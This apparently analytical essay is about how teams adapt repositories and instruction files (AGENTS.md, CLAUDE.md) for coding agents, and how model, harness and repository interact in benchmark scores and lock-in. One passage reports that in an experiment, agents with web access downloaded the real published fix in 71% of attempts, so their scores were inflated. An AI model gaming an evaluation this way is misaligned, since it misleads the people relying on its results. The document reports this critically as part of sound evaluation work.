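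Many rules don't need an explanation. Most programmers can guess that the ferry company stores prices as whole cents to avoid rounding errors. But a line such as "Do not contact the harbour server after 22:00" could be there because of a contract, a nightly backup or a fault fixed two years ago. A developer who doesn't know which will probably leave it in, and this may be one reason instruction files mostly grow.

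It is an open question whether the reasons for rules also help agents. Including the reasons uses tokens in every session, so a team could explain them in another document and put a short link next to each rule. People could then read the explanation when they review the rule, and the agent would read it only when necessary.

### Crediting the AI

A reviewer may also want to know whether an agent wrote the change, but projects disagree about whether to record this. Zarzycki found that 7.5% of projects with rules on commit messages forbid crediting an AI in them, while only 59 projects require it. Among projects with rules on pull request descriptions, more require people to disclose the use of AI (5.8%) than forbid it (1.9%). The commit and pull request rules come mostly from different projects, and the great majority of projects have no rule on the matter.

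The figures don't explain the disagreement. Developers might forbid the credit because they want a person to take full responsibility for the change, or because they find the extra line annoying. Either way, a missing credit doesn't show that a person wrote the code, which makes agents harder to study and code harder to review. A reviewer who knew that an agent had rewritten a function could look for the altered error handling that caused trouble in Patel and colleagues' experiment.

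### Knowledge that people can inspect

Much of what a team knows about its project may exist only in people's heads, where nobody else can check it. Preparing the repository for an agent gives the team a reason to write that knowledge down, and people can use the written version too.

Teaching slides from UT Austin show what can happen when a known problem isn't recorded in a shared file. On Monday, students with Windows computers can't run a course's build command, because one program produces a file path that another misreads. The instructor and the agent spend 40 minutes on the fault and try one repair that fails. On Wednesday, a new session with the same agent writes the faulty line again. The agent can offer to remember the problem, but it would store the note on one laptop, where colleagues and other agents couldn't see it. If the note were in AGENTS.md, everyone could read, correct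 or remove it.

Stack Overflow's *coding guidelines for ai agents and people too* (2026) recommends that teams record their decisions about their code and the reasons for them. If teams did this consistently, far fewer directives would be left unexplained. New employees would have less to work out for themselves, and reviewers could check a change against what the team had agreed.

This argument is strong for rules and review. It is weaker for understanding, because a record helps only the people who read it, and the students who used an agent didn't learn much from the code in front of them. Tests can partly make up for this. Suppose the harbour authority has approved the ferry company's child fare only until January. A developer can write the date and the reason in the repository and add a test that fails in February. Someone then has to look at the fare again, even if everyone has forgotten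 the note.

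## What test results mean when the surroundings have been adapted

Most published test results for coding agents compare models, but a team that has written an instruction file and moved its rules into linters needs to know how much better a new model will do in those surroundings. Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that agents are "commonly evaluated as models but deployed as systems".

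The pass rate can be written as S(m, h, r, t), where m is the model, h the harness, r the repository with its documents and enforced checks, and t the set of tasks. A test that compares two models changes only m. The effect of that change depends on the other three parts, so a model that gains ten points in the test may not gain ten points elsewhere. In the Next.js results, AGENTS.md raised the score of Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 32 points but did not raise that of Claude Opus 5.5, which had already solved every task. A test that varies only the model therefore gives little evidence about a project that has changed the other parts.

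### One upgrade, three values

In this invented example, the ferry company uses a model that loses track of long tasks, so its developers add rules that make the agent stop after every file, run all the tests and write a progress note. A newer model doesn't need this help, and on some tasks the rules use up its time limit. The developers later replace them with rules that suit the new model.

| Repository | Old model | New model |
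|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 50% | 60% |
| Tuned to the old model | 58% | 59% |
| Retuned for the new model | not measured | 68% |

On the untouched repository, the new model raises the score by 10 points. That is the right figure for choosing a model for an unprepared project, and the one benchmarks usually provide.

The company already has the tuned repository, so if it changes the model and leaves everything else alone, it gains 1 point (from 58% to 59%). That is the right figure to use when deciding whether the switch is worthwhile without any other work.

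A year later, an engineer writes a case study that compares the company's result before it adapted anything (50%) with its current result (68%) and reports a gain of 18 points. This figure is also correct, but it combines the effects of a new model and the work on the repository, so a reader who credits all of it to the model will be disappointed.

The company's managers probably want a fourth figure, the gain from upgrading and retuning when the repository already suits the old model. That gain is 10 points (from 58% to 68%), nine of which come from the retuning. It matches the benchmark's figure only by coincidence.

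The old rules add 8 points with the old model and take away 1 with the new one. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one change depends on another. Testing both models on only one version of the repository can't detect it.

### When half the gain came from the users

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) used an experiment with real people to measure an interaction. The experiment used image generators in December 2023, so its results are dated, but its method would also work for instruction files.

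Each of 1,893 participants saw a target image and wrote at least ten prompts to reproduce it as closely as possible. The researchers randomly assigned each person DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with automatic rewriting of prompts, without saying which. People with plain DALL-E 3 came closer to the target. They also wrote prompts that were 24% longer, apparently because they noticed the model could use the extra detail.

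Jahani and colleagues ran each group's prompts through the other group's model to separate the two causes. The table shows average similarity to the target, compared with DALL-E 2 running the prompts people had written for it.

| Prompts written for | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The old prompts scored 0.0084 higher on the new model, 51% of the full improvement. Jahani and colleagues attribute the rest to people changing their prompts, though the evidence for that share is weaker (p = 0.024) than for the model's. The full improvement was modest, about a fifth of a standard deviation.

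The even split also depends on the order of the steps. If we change the prompts first, on DALL-E 2, they add only 0.0020, which could easily be chance. Changing the model then adds 0.0144, or 88% of the total. Both splits are correct, and they differ because the longer prompts were useful mainly to a model that could follow them. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first, which measures what users gain if they upgrade and keep their old prompts. Here that was about half of the total gain.

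When GPT-4 rewrote users' prompts before DALL-E 3 received them, DALL-E 3's advantage over DALL-E 2 shrank by 58%. GPT-4 often added details that were not in the target image, so automatic rewriting did not replace the users' own adaptation. In terms of the formula, the rewriting was a change of harness, and it made the improvement between models look much smaller than it was.

The 51% can't be carried over to coding agents, because participants had 25 minutes and a single picture to copy, while a team may adapt a repository for months. But a team could borrow the method by testing the new model with the old instruction file and the old model with the new file.

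### How much the harness changes the score

Several comparisons suggest that the harness greatly affects a model's score. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) cites scores of 52.1% and 57.8% for the same model in two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The harness with the lower score used about 65 times as many input tokens.

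Few such comparisons include a rerun, in which the same model attempts the same tasks in the same harness again. Liu and Han (2026) included one in *What Does a Harness Buy?*. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model only a command line. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a rerun typically switched 13% of the results between pass and fail. Changing the harness also switched 13%, while changing the model switched 26%.

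No harness was consistently best. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. On a larger set of easier tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored almost the same in all three harnesses on its first run. On the second, it scored 3.4 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. If Liu and Han had made only the second run, they could have published a harness effect. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer significant.

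These results also cast doubt on the 20-point spread between eight harnesses in the 25-task test that Zaninotto found. Liu and Han calculate that even with 45 tasks, a comparison of two harnesses would detect a true 13-point difference only about half the time. With 25 tasks, luck alone could easily put the best and worst of eight harnesses 20 points apart.

Some combinations of model and harness did differ by more than chance. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on the larger set. The likely reason is that when a response reached the maximum length, Claude Code asked the model to continue and OpenCode did not. Reaching the limit ended 34 of OpenCode's attempts, and all but one of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points. A team that chose its harness based on one model's result and then used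 the other model would have chosen badly.

The harness had a larger effect on cost, again depending on the model. With Opus 5.5 the most expensive harness cost 8% more per task than the cheapest, but with GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Part of the difference comes from the text each harness sends with every request, about 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent.

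*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) agrees that the model usually matters more than the harness. After adjusting for benchmark difficulty, it found that the gap between the best and worst models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst harnesses. The exact ratio means little, since including one very weak model would increase it.

A harness can still make a large difference when the context window is small. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in two configurations with a window of only 20,480 tokens. One kept the whole conversation and stopped when the window was full. The other shortened old tool results and interrupted the model when it kept repeating a failed command. The model solved 43 of 169 tasks with the first configuration and 72 with the second. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the results were close. Shortening old output is therefore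 very useful to someone running a small model on a machine with little memory, but perhaps useless to a team with a million-token window.

### Why benchmarks understate and demonstrations overstate

SWE-bench measures something close to the top row of the ferry company's table. Khatri excluded all its repositories from his experiment because none of them has a maintained AGENTS.md, and Gloaguen and colleagues had to generate instruction files for the SWE-bench repositories they used. A team that has prepared its repository may therefore get better results from a model than the model's SWE-bench score suggests.

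How much adaptation improves results depends on what the model lacked. Developers' instruction files made little difference on ordinary Python tasks, but Vercel's index of new documentation made a large difference. The repositories in SWE-bench contain nothing written for agents, but they are popular public projects that models know from training. A company's private code may lack material for agents and also be unfamiliar to the model.

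That familiarity can instead inflate a benchmark score. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had access to the web, and in 71% of attempts with DeepSeek and Qwen models they downloaded the project's real fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access. The ferry company's next bug has no published fix to download, so a score from such a test would have greatly overstated an agent's ability to fix it.

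Test results also depend on the choice of tasks. Khatri calls a task borderline if an agent passes it on some attempts and fails it on others. These tasks are the most likely to show a small benefit from an instruction file, because an agent that always passes has no room to improve. Of the 15 tasks that both of his agents attempted, 6 were borderline for only one agent. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 passed one task in four of nine attempts, while Codex with GPT-5.5 failed it every time. On another, Sonnet 4.6 always passed and GPT-5.5 passed six times out of nine.

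The figure of 6 is rough, because with so few attempts some tasks will look borderline by luck. But it suggests a problem for anyone testing adaptations across an upgrade. If the ferry company chooses tasks that its old model sometimes fails, the new model may pass nearly all of them with or without new rules. The company would conclude that retuning is useless, when the tasks were just too easy to show a benefit.

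Demonstrations tend to err in the opposite direction, because the presenter chooses all four parts of the formula. OpenAI's agent-first team shows what Codex can do in a repository that engineers spent months preparing for it, while Symphony struggled in an unprepared one. A company that copies the team's AGENTS.md gets that file but not the linters, the fixed layers or the engineers who maintain them. A fair demonstration would include the same tasks in a copy of the repository without the adaptations.

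### What part unwritten knowledge played in METR's trial

A pass rate also leaves out the person who works with the agent. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran the best-known trial of how AI affects people who already know their project well. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 developers who completed 246 real tasks between February and June 2025, in repositories they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

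The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI (confidence interval 2 to 39%). They had expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had done so by 20%.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including knowledge the developers had never written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor and said it chose the wrong places to make changes. Another said the model couldn't know that an odd case of backward compatibility required a particular line.

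The trial's evidence for instruction files, which are meant to supply this kind of knowledge, is thin. It consists of the developers' comments, and the researchers often asked targeted questions to investigate their initial hypotheses, so they can't rule out bias. Four other causes also contributed to the slowdown, including over-optimism about AI and the models' low reliability; the developers rejected more than half of what Cursor generated. The trial didn't vary how much of a project's knowledge was written down, so it can't show how much of the 19% slowdown better documentation would have prevented. The developer who mentioned backward compatibility also said that this sort of knowledge was very hard to give to the model.

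Developers lost more time on the kinds of task they knew best. They may have known things the model didn't, but they may also have been so fast on their own that any help would have slowed them down.

The paper mentions early evidence that agents using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and working alone in some of the same repositories often got the main functionality right but left out documentation or tests, or broke the style rules. A team can write down or enforce these requirements, and hidden tests would miss most of them.

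METR began a second round in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) estimates that AI reduced working time by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. Both confidence intervals include zero. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call these estimates unreliable and say AI probably helped more than they show.

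The trouble was that developers had adapted to AI. Some refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. Between 30 and 50% said they held back certain tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting anything that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and couldn't say how long a task had taken. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Taking AI away from developers like these changes more than which tools they use, so their work without it is no longer a normal baseline, just as the ferry company's tuned repository is no longer a neutral place to test a new model.

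A newer METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids this difficulty by comparing two models on the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a model-training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that the newer model helped on that task. But the pilot used only one task and one set of surroundings, so it can't show whether the advantage would be larger or smaller in a repository that a team had tuned to Opus 4.6.

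### A design that would separate the effects

To find out, researchers would have to cross the models with the repositories, so that every model attempts every task in every version. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of models and harnesses on medical tasks, splits its scores in a way that also suits this problem. With repositories in place of harnesses, the score of model m in repository r on run k is

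S(m, r, k) = μ + α(m) + β(r) + γ(m, r) + ε(m, r, k)

Here μ is the overall average, α is the model's general advantage and β is the repository's. The interaction, γ, is the extra gain or loss from pairing a particular model with a particular repository, and ε is the variation between runs. Separating γ from ε requires running each pairing more than once.

The smallest useful version tests an old and a new model, each in an original and an adapted repository. A third repository, retuned for the new model, would fill the remaining cell in the ferry company's table and show whether the old model can still work there. The three repositories should behave identically, like the paired repositories that Trivedi and Schmitt built. The harness should stay the same throughout. If researchers vary it too, they need measures that mean the same thing in every harness. Khatri at first sorted tasks by their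 number of turns and wrongly dropped eight demanding ones, because Codex records a whole session as a single turn.

The people who tune the repositories should spend the same number of hours on each model. They should not see the test tasks, because they may then write rules that fit the test and little else. Lewis set the rules for shortening text partly through trial runs on the same families of benchmarks, and acknowledges that the results therefore don't come from a separate set of tasks.

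Such an experiment would need roughly 240 to 400 tasks to detect an interaction of 10 points, about twice the 120 to 200 that Khatri estimated for a simple effect of that size. It needs more tasks because an interaction is a difference between two differences, so estimates of it vary more. Few companies have that many suitable tasks, but a benchmark's maintainers or a model supplier could run the experiment.

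The researchers should also record how long people spend reviewing the results, because the pass rate won't show whether changes made in adapted repositories are easier to check. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a study of software work at 718 companies, found that coding agents increased coding productivity but output did not rise to match. Reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision.

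Reviewers should therefore receive changes from all the versions without knowing which model or repository each one came from, and nobody should review the same task twice. They should work on one change at a time, so that they can time themselves more reliably than METR's developers could. The total should also include the hours spent on tuning. Suppose retuning raises the ferry company's pass rate from 59% to 68% but lengthens the average review from 12 minutes to 15. For every hundred tasks, the company would get nine more working changes and spend five more hours on review.

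## Does adaptation tie a project to one model?

Suppose the ferry company has spent months preparing its repository for one model, and a rival supplier releases a better or cheaper one. Lock-in is any difficulty in switching that comes from the earlier adaptation. The company may have put its rules in a file that only one supplier's tool reads. It may have written rules to make up for a quirk of the model (a habit, gap or false belief) that the next model may not share. Or the supplier may have trained its model in its own harness, so the model does worse in any other.

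Changing the file format now takes minutes. Rules written for a model's quirk are harder to remove, because people forget why they added them. The effect of training is the hardest to judge, since outsiders can't see how suppliers train their models.

### One file for most agents

In early 2025, most projects that wrote instructions for an agent put them in CLAUDE.md. This soon changed, according to Zarzycki's dates for each project's first surviving instruction file.

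| First file dated | New adopters | CLAUDE.md first | AGENTS.md first | Both at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to August 2025 | 536 | 73.7% | 23.9% | 2.4% |
| September to December 2025 | 759 | 36.8% | 54.2% | 9.1% |
| January to April 2026 | 2,178 | 35.9% | 48.3% | 15.8% |
| May to 16 October 2026 | 2,532 | 17.1% | 60.0% | 22.9% |

A project that renamed its CLAUDE.md to AGENTS.md looks as though it began with AGENTS.md. Zarzycki checked 800 of the projects that seemed to have started with AGENTS.md and found that only 3.8% had renamed the file, too few to explain the trend.

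Claude Code didn't read AGENTS.md on its own until 18 September 2026. Five days later, Anthropic extended this to people who use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services. The change had no visible effect on new projects: 60.8% started with AGENTS.md in the 29 days before it and 68.6% in the 29 days after, which fits the existing trend. Most new projects were therefore already using the shared name before Claude Code read it.

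They managed this by making one file point to the other. Of the 2,388 projects with both files, 1,540 have a CLAUDE.md that just points to AGENTS.md, 182 do the reverse, and 598 keep separate content in each. The change also appears to take little work, since 396 projects began with a CLAUDE.md and later turned it into a pointer, two-thirds of them in the same commit that created AGENTS.md.

Suppliers' agents also read each other's instruction files. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now supports AGENTS.md custom instructions* (2025), Copilot's agent accepts AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md and Google's GEMINI.md as well as its own format. For people with an older file, the instructions on the AGENTS.md website are to rename it and leave a link under the old name, which takes one line of commands. The AGENTS.md format now belongs to a foundation instead of the companies that created it, so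 it would be harder for one of those companies to change the format to suit its own agent.

By default, Claude Code reads AGENTS.md only if it finds no CLAUDE.md in the working directory or above it. Anthropic explains that a private CLAUDE.local.md counts too, so if a developer creates one for personal notes, Claude Code stops loading the team's AGENTS.md on that developer's computer. A setting makes it read both kinds of file.

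Whether Claude sees the rules in AGENTS.md also depends on how *CLAUDE.md* refers to that file. In QEMU, an open-source program that imitates computer hardware, *CLAUDE.md* has a written pointer telling Claude to read and follow AGENTS.md. Anthropic warns that Claude sees the rules behind such a pointer only if it decides to open the file. The line `@AGENTS.md` loads them every time. In Zarzycki's census, 771 projects use that line with little or nothing else, while 140 rely on a short pointer.

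Harness settings are less portable than instructions. Claude Code's `/import` command brings over another agent's instruction files, skills, custom commands and connections to outside tools. Anthropic's list of what the command imports doesn't include permission rules or hooks (scripts the harness runs at fixed moments, such as after an edit). If the ferry company blocks `npm publish` with a Claude Code permission rule, it will probably have to write that rule again for Codex. A test or linter in the repository works with either agent, so it is the better choice when it can do the same job.

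### Adapting to what a model gets wrong

A file that every agent can read may still contain rules that suit only one of them. The block that Next.js inserts is a mild case. It warns the model that the framework may have changed since the model was trained. This is reasonable for every model, since all training has a cutoff, and a model already trained on the new version only processes a few extra tokens. Turborepo, Nx, Laravel Boost and the issue tracker Beads insert similar blocks. Together with Next.js, they account for 93 of the instruction sets that Zarzycki examined.

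Other projects have changed their products. Soundslice, a website for learning music, has a scanner that turns pictures of sheet music into interactive notation. In 2025 its co-founder Adrian Holovaty noticed that people were uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained guitar tablature typed in ordinary characters. ChatGPT had told them that Soundslice could play this tablature. Soundslice didn't support the format, so the company built an importer for it.

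Steve Yegge did something similar on a larger scale with Beads, which he designed for coding agents. He watched which commands agents tried, and when they guessed one that didn't exist, he often made it work. By his account, Beads ended up with more than a hundred subcommands, many with aliases and alternative spellings, and agents now guess right nearly every time.

Neither change stops anyone from using another model. A guitarist can use Soundslice's importer without ever using ChatGPT. But the company has to maintain a feature it built because of one assistant's mistake, and it can't remove that feature as easily as it could delete a line from a text file. Yegge's commands might suit other models too, since models learn from much of the same public code and may make the same guesses. He could test this by giving Beads to a model he hadn't watched and counting the commands that fail.

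The danger with instructions is that a rule written for a model's quirk stays in place after the quirk is gone, as happened with the rules that made the ferry company's agent stop after every file.

### What suppliers tell users to remove

Anthropic has removed parts of its own harness for this reason, such as the workaround for Sonnet 4.5 that Opus 4.5 didn't need. Since 10 September 2026, it has also turned on Claude's task-list tools by default only for older models, up to Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5. If the ferry company's instructions say to track every step with one of those tools, a newer model can't follow that rule unless someone switches the tools back on.

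On 25 September, Anthropic added a command, `/doctor prompt-audit`, that has Claude look for instructions written for older models, rules that contradict each other, and references to files that no longer exist. It covers CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md, skills and several other kinds of file. Anthropic says Claude proposes edits but changes nothing until the user agrees. Releasebot's *Claude Code Updates & Release Notes* lists a similar command for people who build their own agents. That command looks for outdated parts, such as limits on how many steps an agent may take and reminders that the harness inserts.

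These commands are useful, but they could also create new lock-in. The audit is part of Claude's own tool, so it presumably treats as outdated whatever current Claude models no longer need. But an AGENTS.md file may also serve Codex or a cheaper model that still depends on a rule the audit would delete. A team that uses several models should test a proposed deletion with each of them before accepting it.

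The team also has little time to tune its rules before the next model comes out. Between 1 September and 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Even Anthropic doesn't tune everything at once. On 5 October, 13 days after Opus 5.5 came out, Claude Code's review command had special settings for some models but none for Opus 5.5.

A team may not get to choose when it switches models. When Fable 5.2 came out, Claude Code moved Pro and Max users who had selected Fable 5.1 to the newest Fable model, though they could switch back. Organisations can prevent this with a setting that blocks each new version until an administrator approves it. The ferry company could use the time before approval to try its old rules with the new model.

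### Why old rules stay in the file

Somebody still has to decide which rules to delete, and people rarely do. In *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, Chakrabarti (2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the histories of 1,867 GitHub repositories, counting a slightly reworded instruction as the same one. On average, the number of instructions in a file grew by 226% over its recorded life.

A minority of files account for much of that average. The median file grew by only about 19%, and in 26.6% of repositories with more than one version, the number of instructions fell. The repositories come from the collection that Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues used earlier, so the two studies are not fully independent evidence that files grow.

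Chakrabarti attributes this to people forgetting why they added an instruction. The reason is obvious at the time, for example when an agent has just broken something. A few months later, nobody knows whether the problem would come back without the rule. Keeping it seems safer than deleting it, which might cause a fault that someone then has to explain.

Testing each rule separately won't show which rules are necessary. Suppose the ferry company's file contains both "Run `pnpm test` before finishing" and "Never report a task as done while tests fail". If a developer removes either line, the agent still runs the tests because of the other, so both look unnecessary. If the developer removes both, the agent may stop testing. To be certain, the developer would have to try every combination of rules. The median file in the study has 39 instructions in its final version, which gives about 550 billion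 combinations.

The histories fit this explanation. The chance that a rule is deleted falls with its age, but it should rise if people mainly deleted rules because they had gone out of date. People also delete their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, perhaps because they are more likely to remember the reasons for them.

With Chakrabarti's estimates, the chance that someone deletes an instruction at the a-th edit after its creation is

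h(a) = 0.072 × e^(−0.222a)

This gives 5.8% at the first edit and halves about every three edits, so it is under 1% by the tenth and under 0.1% by the twentieth. To find the share of instructions that nobody ever deletes, we multiply the chances of surviving each edit:

S = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × (1 − h(3)) × … ≈ 0.745

The product levels off at 74.5% instead of falling to zero because the later chances of deletion are too small to change it much. If people add A instructions at each edit, the file has roughly A × 0.745 × t instructions after t edits, which grows without limit.

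For example, if the ferry company adds two instructions at each edit, it will have added 200 after 100 edits, and about 149 of them will stay for good. After 200 edits, the file will have about 298 permanent instructions.

A second company also adds two instructions at each edit, but it deletes 5% of its file every time, regardless of the instructions' age. Its file stops growing at 40 instructions, because 5% of 40 is two. The file stays short because old instructions remain as easy to delete as new ones.

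Chakrabarti's 74.5% excludes wholesale rewrites, in which a single commit removes at least three-quarters of a file's instructions. These rewrites account for 67.2% of all the instructions that disappeared. Files therefore tend to grow for a while, shrink suddenly and start growing again.

Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and after their first rewrite. The rewrite cut the median file by 73.1%. The file then grew by 4.8% per commit, compared with 2.8% before the rewrite, but because it was much smaller, it gained only about half as many instructions per commit as before.

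Some of the regrowth restores instructions that a rewrite removed. Of all the instructions people added back to a file, 60% had been removed in a rewrite. People may have deleted a useful rule, seen the agent make the old mistake again, and put the rule back.

Forgetting may explain the falling chance of deletion, but it could also fall because bad instructions are removed quickly and the good ones remain. Chakrabarti found that this second explanation fitted the data much worse than forgetting under one method of estimation, but nearly as well under another. Files would keep growing under the second explanation too, but more of the old rules would be worth keeping.

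We can't tell from the study how many of the surviving rules are useless, because a growing project may need more rules. The evidence is weak for Chakrabarti's claim that files grow until agents stop functioning. The commit's subject line mentioned that the file was too long in about 5% of 1,018 rewrites, and that it had stopped working in none. McMillan also found no drop in compliance in files of up to 500 lines.

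### Keeping the reason with the rule

If old rules persist because the reasons for them were forgotten, recording the reasons should help. Chakrabarti tested this with 184 small writing tasks from IFEval, a benchmark whose requirements a program can check, such as using no commas or writing exactly four paragraphs. Chakrabarti hid the two or three requirements in each task.

One copy of Claude Haiku 4.5 did the writing, and another maintained its file of instructions. After each attempt, the maintaining copy received pass or fail results for two randomly chosen requirements, with only a vague complaint about any failure. It could then add or delete instructions. Each round used a fresh copy, so only what was in the file carried over from earlier rounds.

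In one version of the experiment, the maintaining model attached a note to each instruction. The note recorded which failure had prompted the instruction, what the model thought the hidden requirement was and what would prove it wrong. The next maintaining model could read these notes, but the writing model never saw them. These were the results after 51 rounds, with excess length measured against IFEval's original instructions:

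| Notes available to the maintaining model | Instructions | Excess length | Requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.6 | 211.3% | 44.0% |
| Generic comments | 5.3 | 147.9% | 42.6% |
| Recorded reasons | 2.2 | 1.4% | 44.0% |

The first figure for excess length could be off by about 100 percentage points, but the difference between the first and last rows is unlikely to be due to chance. Recorded reasons kept the instructions short and made the results neither better nor worse. In a separate check, IFEval's original instructions met 85.6% of the requirements. The maintaining models reached only about half that figure, with or without notes.

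The kind of note also mattered. In shorter runs of 15 rounds, the instructions stayed almost as long with free-form notes as with no notes. Notes from unrelated tasks made the instructions just as short as relevant notes did, but the writing model then met 5.1 percentage points fewer requirements. Irrelevant notes apparently led the maintaining model to delete rules without helping it choose the right ones.

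When models maintained instruction files without notes, the more capable ones wrote longer files. After 15 rounds, Haiku 4.5's file had 1.7 times as many instructions as the original, Sonnet 5's had 3.1 times as many and Opus 5's had 6.7 times as many. Agents already help write many instruction files, so a team's file may grow faster after it upgrades its model.

In a test on 11 real instruction files, Opus 5.5 reconstructed the reasons for the rules from each project's history, and Sonnet 5 used them to shorten the files. Two other models then judged how well Haiku 4.5 followed the projects' instructions. It followed 44.2% of them with these files, 37.6% with files that Sonnet 5 had shortened without the reasons, and 37.5% with the projects' own rewrites. The experiment shows that reasons can make pruning safer. Chakrabarti's headline figure is a relative improvement of 17.7%, but the original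 files scored 42.1%, so the gain over leaving them alone was only about two points.

The main experiment also used the same writing model throughout, and the requirements never changed, so it can't show whether recorded reasons would help a team remove an old workaround after a model upgrade. They plausibly would, because a team with a note describing the old model's problem would know what to check in the new one.

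Few projects record such notes. Chakrabarti found phrases such as "because" or "so that" in 0.9% of instructions, although Zarzycki, using models to classify directives, found that about a quarter gave a reason. A keyword search misses reasons that are worded differently or given in the next sentence, which probably explains much of the difference. Files with at least one such phrase had a third fewer wholesale rewrites, but their maintainers may have been more careful in general.

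Chakrabarti wants the makers of coding agents to support comments in instruction files. Claude Code already does, in a limited way. Before it gives a CLAUDE.md file to the model, it removes any HTML comment that stands on its own lines. The comment stays visible to people, and to Claude when it opens the file to edit it, which is close to the arrangement in the experiment. The ferry company could write:

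```
<!-- Added March 2026 for [model]. It lost track of long tasks.
     Delete if a newer model finishes them without this rule. -->
- After each file, run all tests and write a progress note.
```

Another agent might load the comment along with the rule, which would use some tokens but probably do little harm. When Chakrabarti showed the notes to the writing model too, the files were somewhat longer, but the share of requirements it met didn't change significantly.

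### Models trained in their own harness

A team can delete a rule, but it can't change how a supplier trained a model. Willison (2026), in *How I think about Codex*, quotes Gabriel Chua, who helps developers use OpenAI's products, as saying that "Codex models are trained in the presence of the harness". During training, the models learn to use the harness's tools, work through its repeated steps, check their own results and continue after it has shortened the conversation. OpenAI also shapes the harness around how the models plan and recover from mistakes. Willison says he hadn't seen anyone at OpenAI confirm this before.

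A model that has practised with one file-editing tool might make more mistakes with a different one. If so, a team that switched from a Codex model to Claude but kept OpenAI's Codex harness would get less from Claude than it could. The team could change the harness too, or inspect and adapt the Codex harness, which is open source. But changing the harness means rebuilding the permission rules and hooks, so training a model on one tool format can create extra work for teams that switch.

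Chua describes how OpenAI trains its models but doesn't say how much worse they do elsewhere. The best evidence is about Claude. In Liu and Han's experiment, Opus 5.5 did about as well on hard tasks in two other harnesses as in Claude Code. Opus 4.5 had earlier scored higher in Claude Code than in a standard harness, but Claude Code may have been the better harness for any model.

Liu and Han didn't run the Codex harness, so their results don't show whether OpenAI's models have an advantage there. To find out, researchers would need to run a Codex model and a Claude model in both companies' harnesses. If each model did better in its own company's harness, training would be a likely cause, but if both did better in the same one, that harness would be the better of the two.

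### What a switch might cost

No good measurement exists of how much performance a team loses when it moves a carefully tuned instruction file to another model. Cheng and colleagues came closest. They found that a skill file could help one model and hurt another, but they had not tuned the skills to one model before trying them on the next. In Jahani and colleagues' experiment with image generators, old prompts still did slightly better on the new model than on the old one, so in that case lock-in meant missing a further improvement rather than losing performance.

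Running the new model with both the old file and a retuned one would measure the loss from keeping the old file. Sudden withdrawals could also provide evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models temporarily, and teams that relied on them had to use something else. Those teams' pass rates before and after the switch would show how well their rules worked with the replacement, but there seem to be no published figures.

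Even without a measurement, a team has a financial reason to keep its instructions portable. For requests of ordinary length, Anthropic charges 40 times as much per token for Opus 5.5 as for Haiku 5.5. If the ferry company's rules also work with Haiku, it can save money by giving Haiku the simple tasks. The saving would be smaller than the price difference suggests, because a weaker model may need more attempts.

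The company can keep most of its adaptations portable by separating facts about the project from rules for a particular model. The facts would go in AGENTS.md, where any agent can use them. Its CLAUDE.md would load that file with `@AGENTS.md` and add the few rules that only Claude needs, each with a note of the problem that prompted it. In Zarzycki's census, 101 projects already have a CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md and adds more content. The separation isn't perfect, because some tools, including Copilot's agent, also read CLAUDE.md. But if the company moves from Claude to Codex, it will know which rules to reconsider first.
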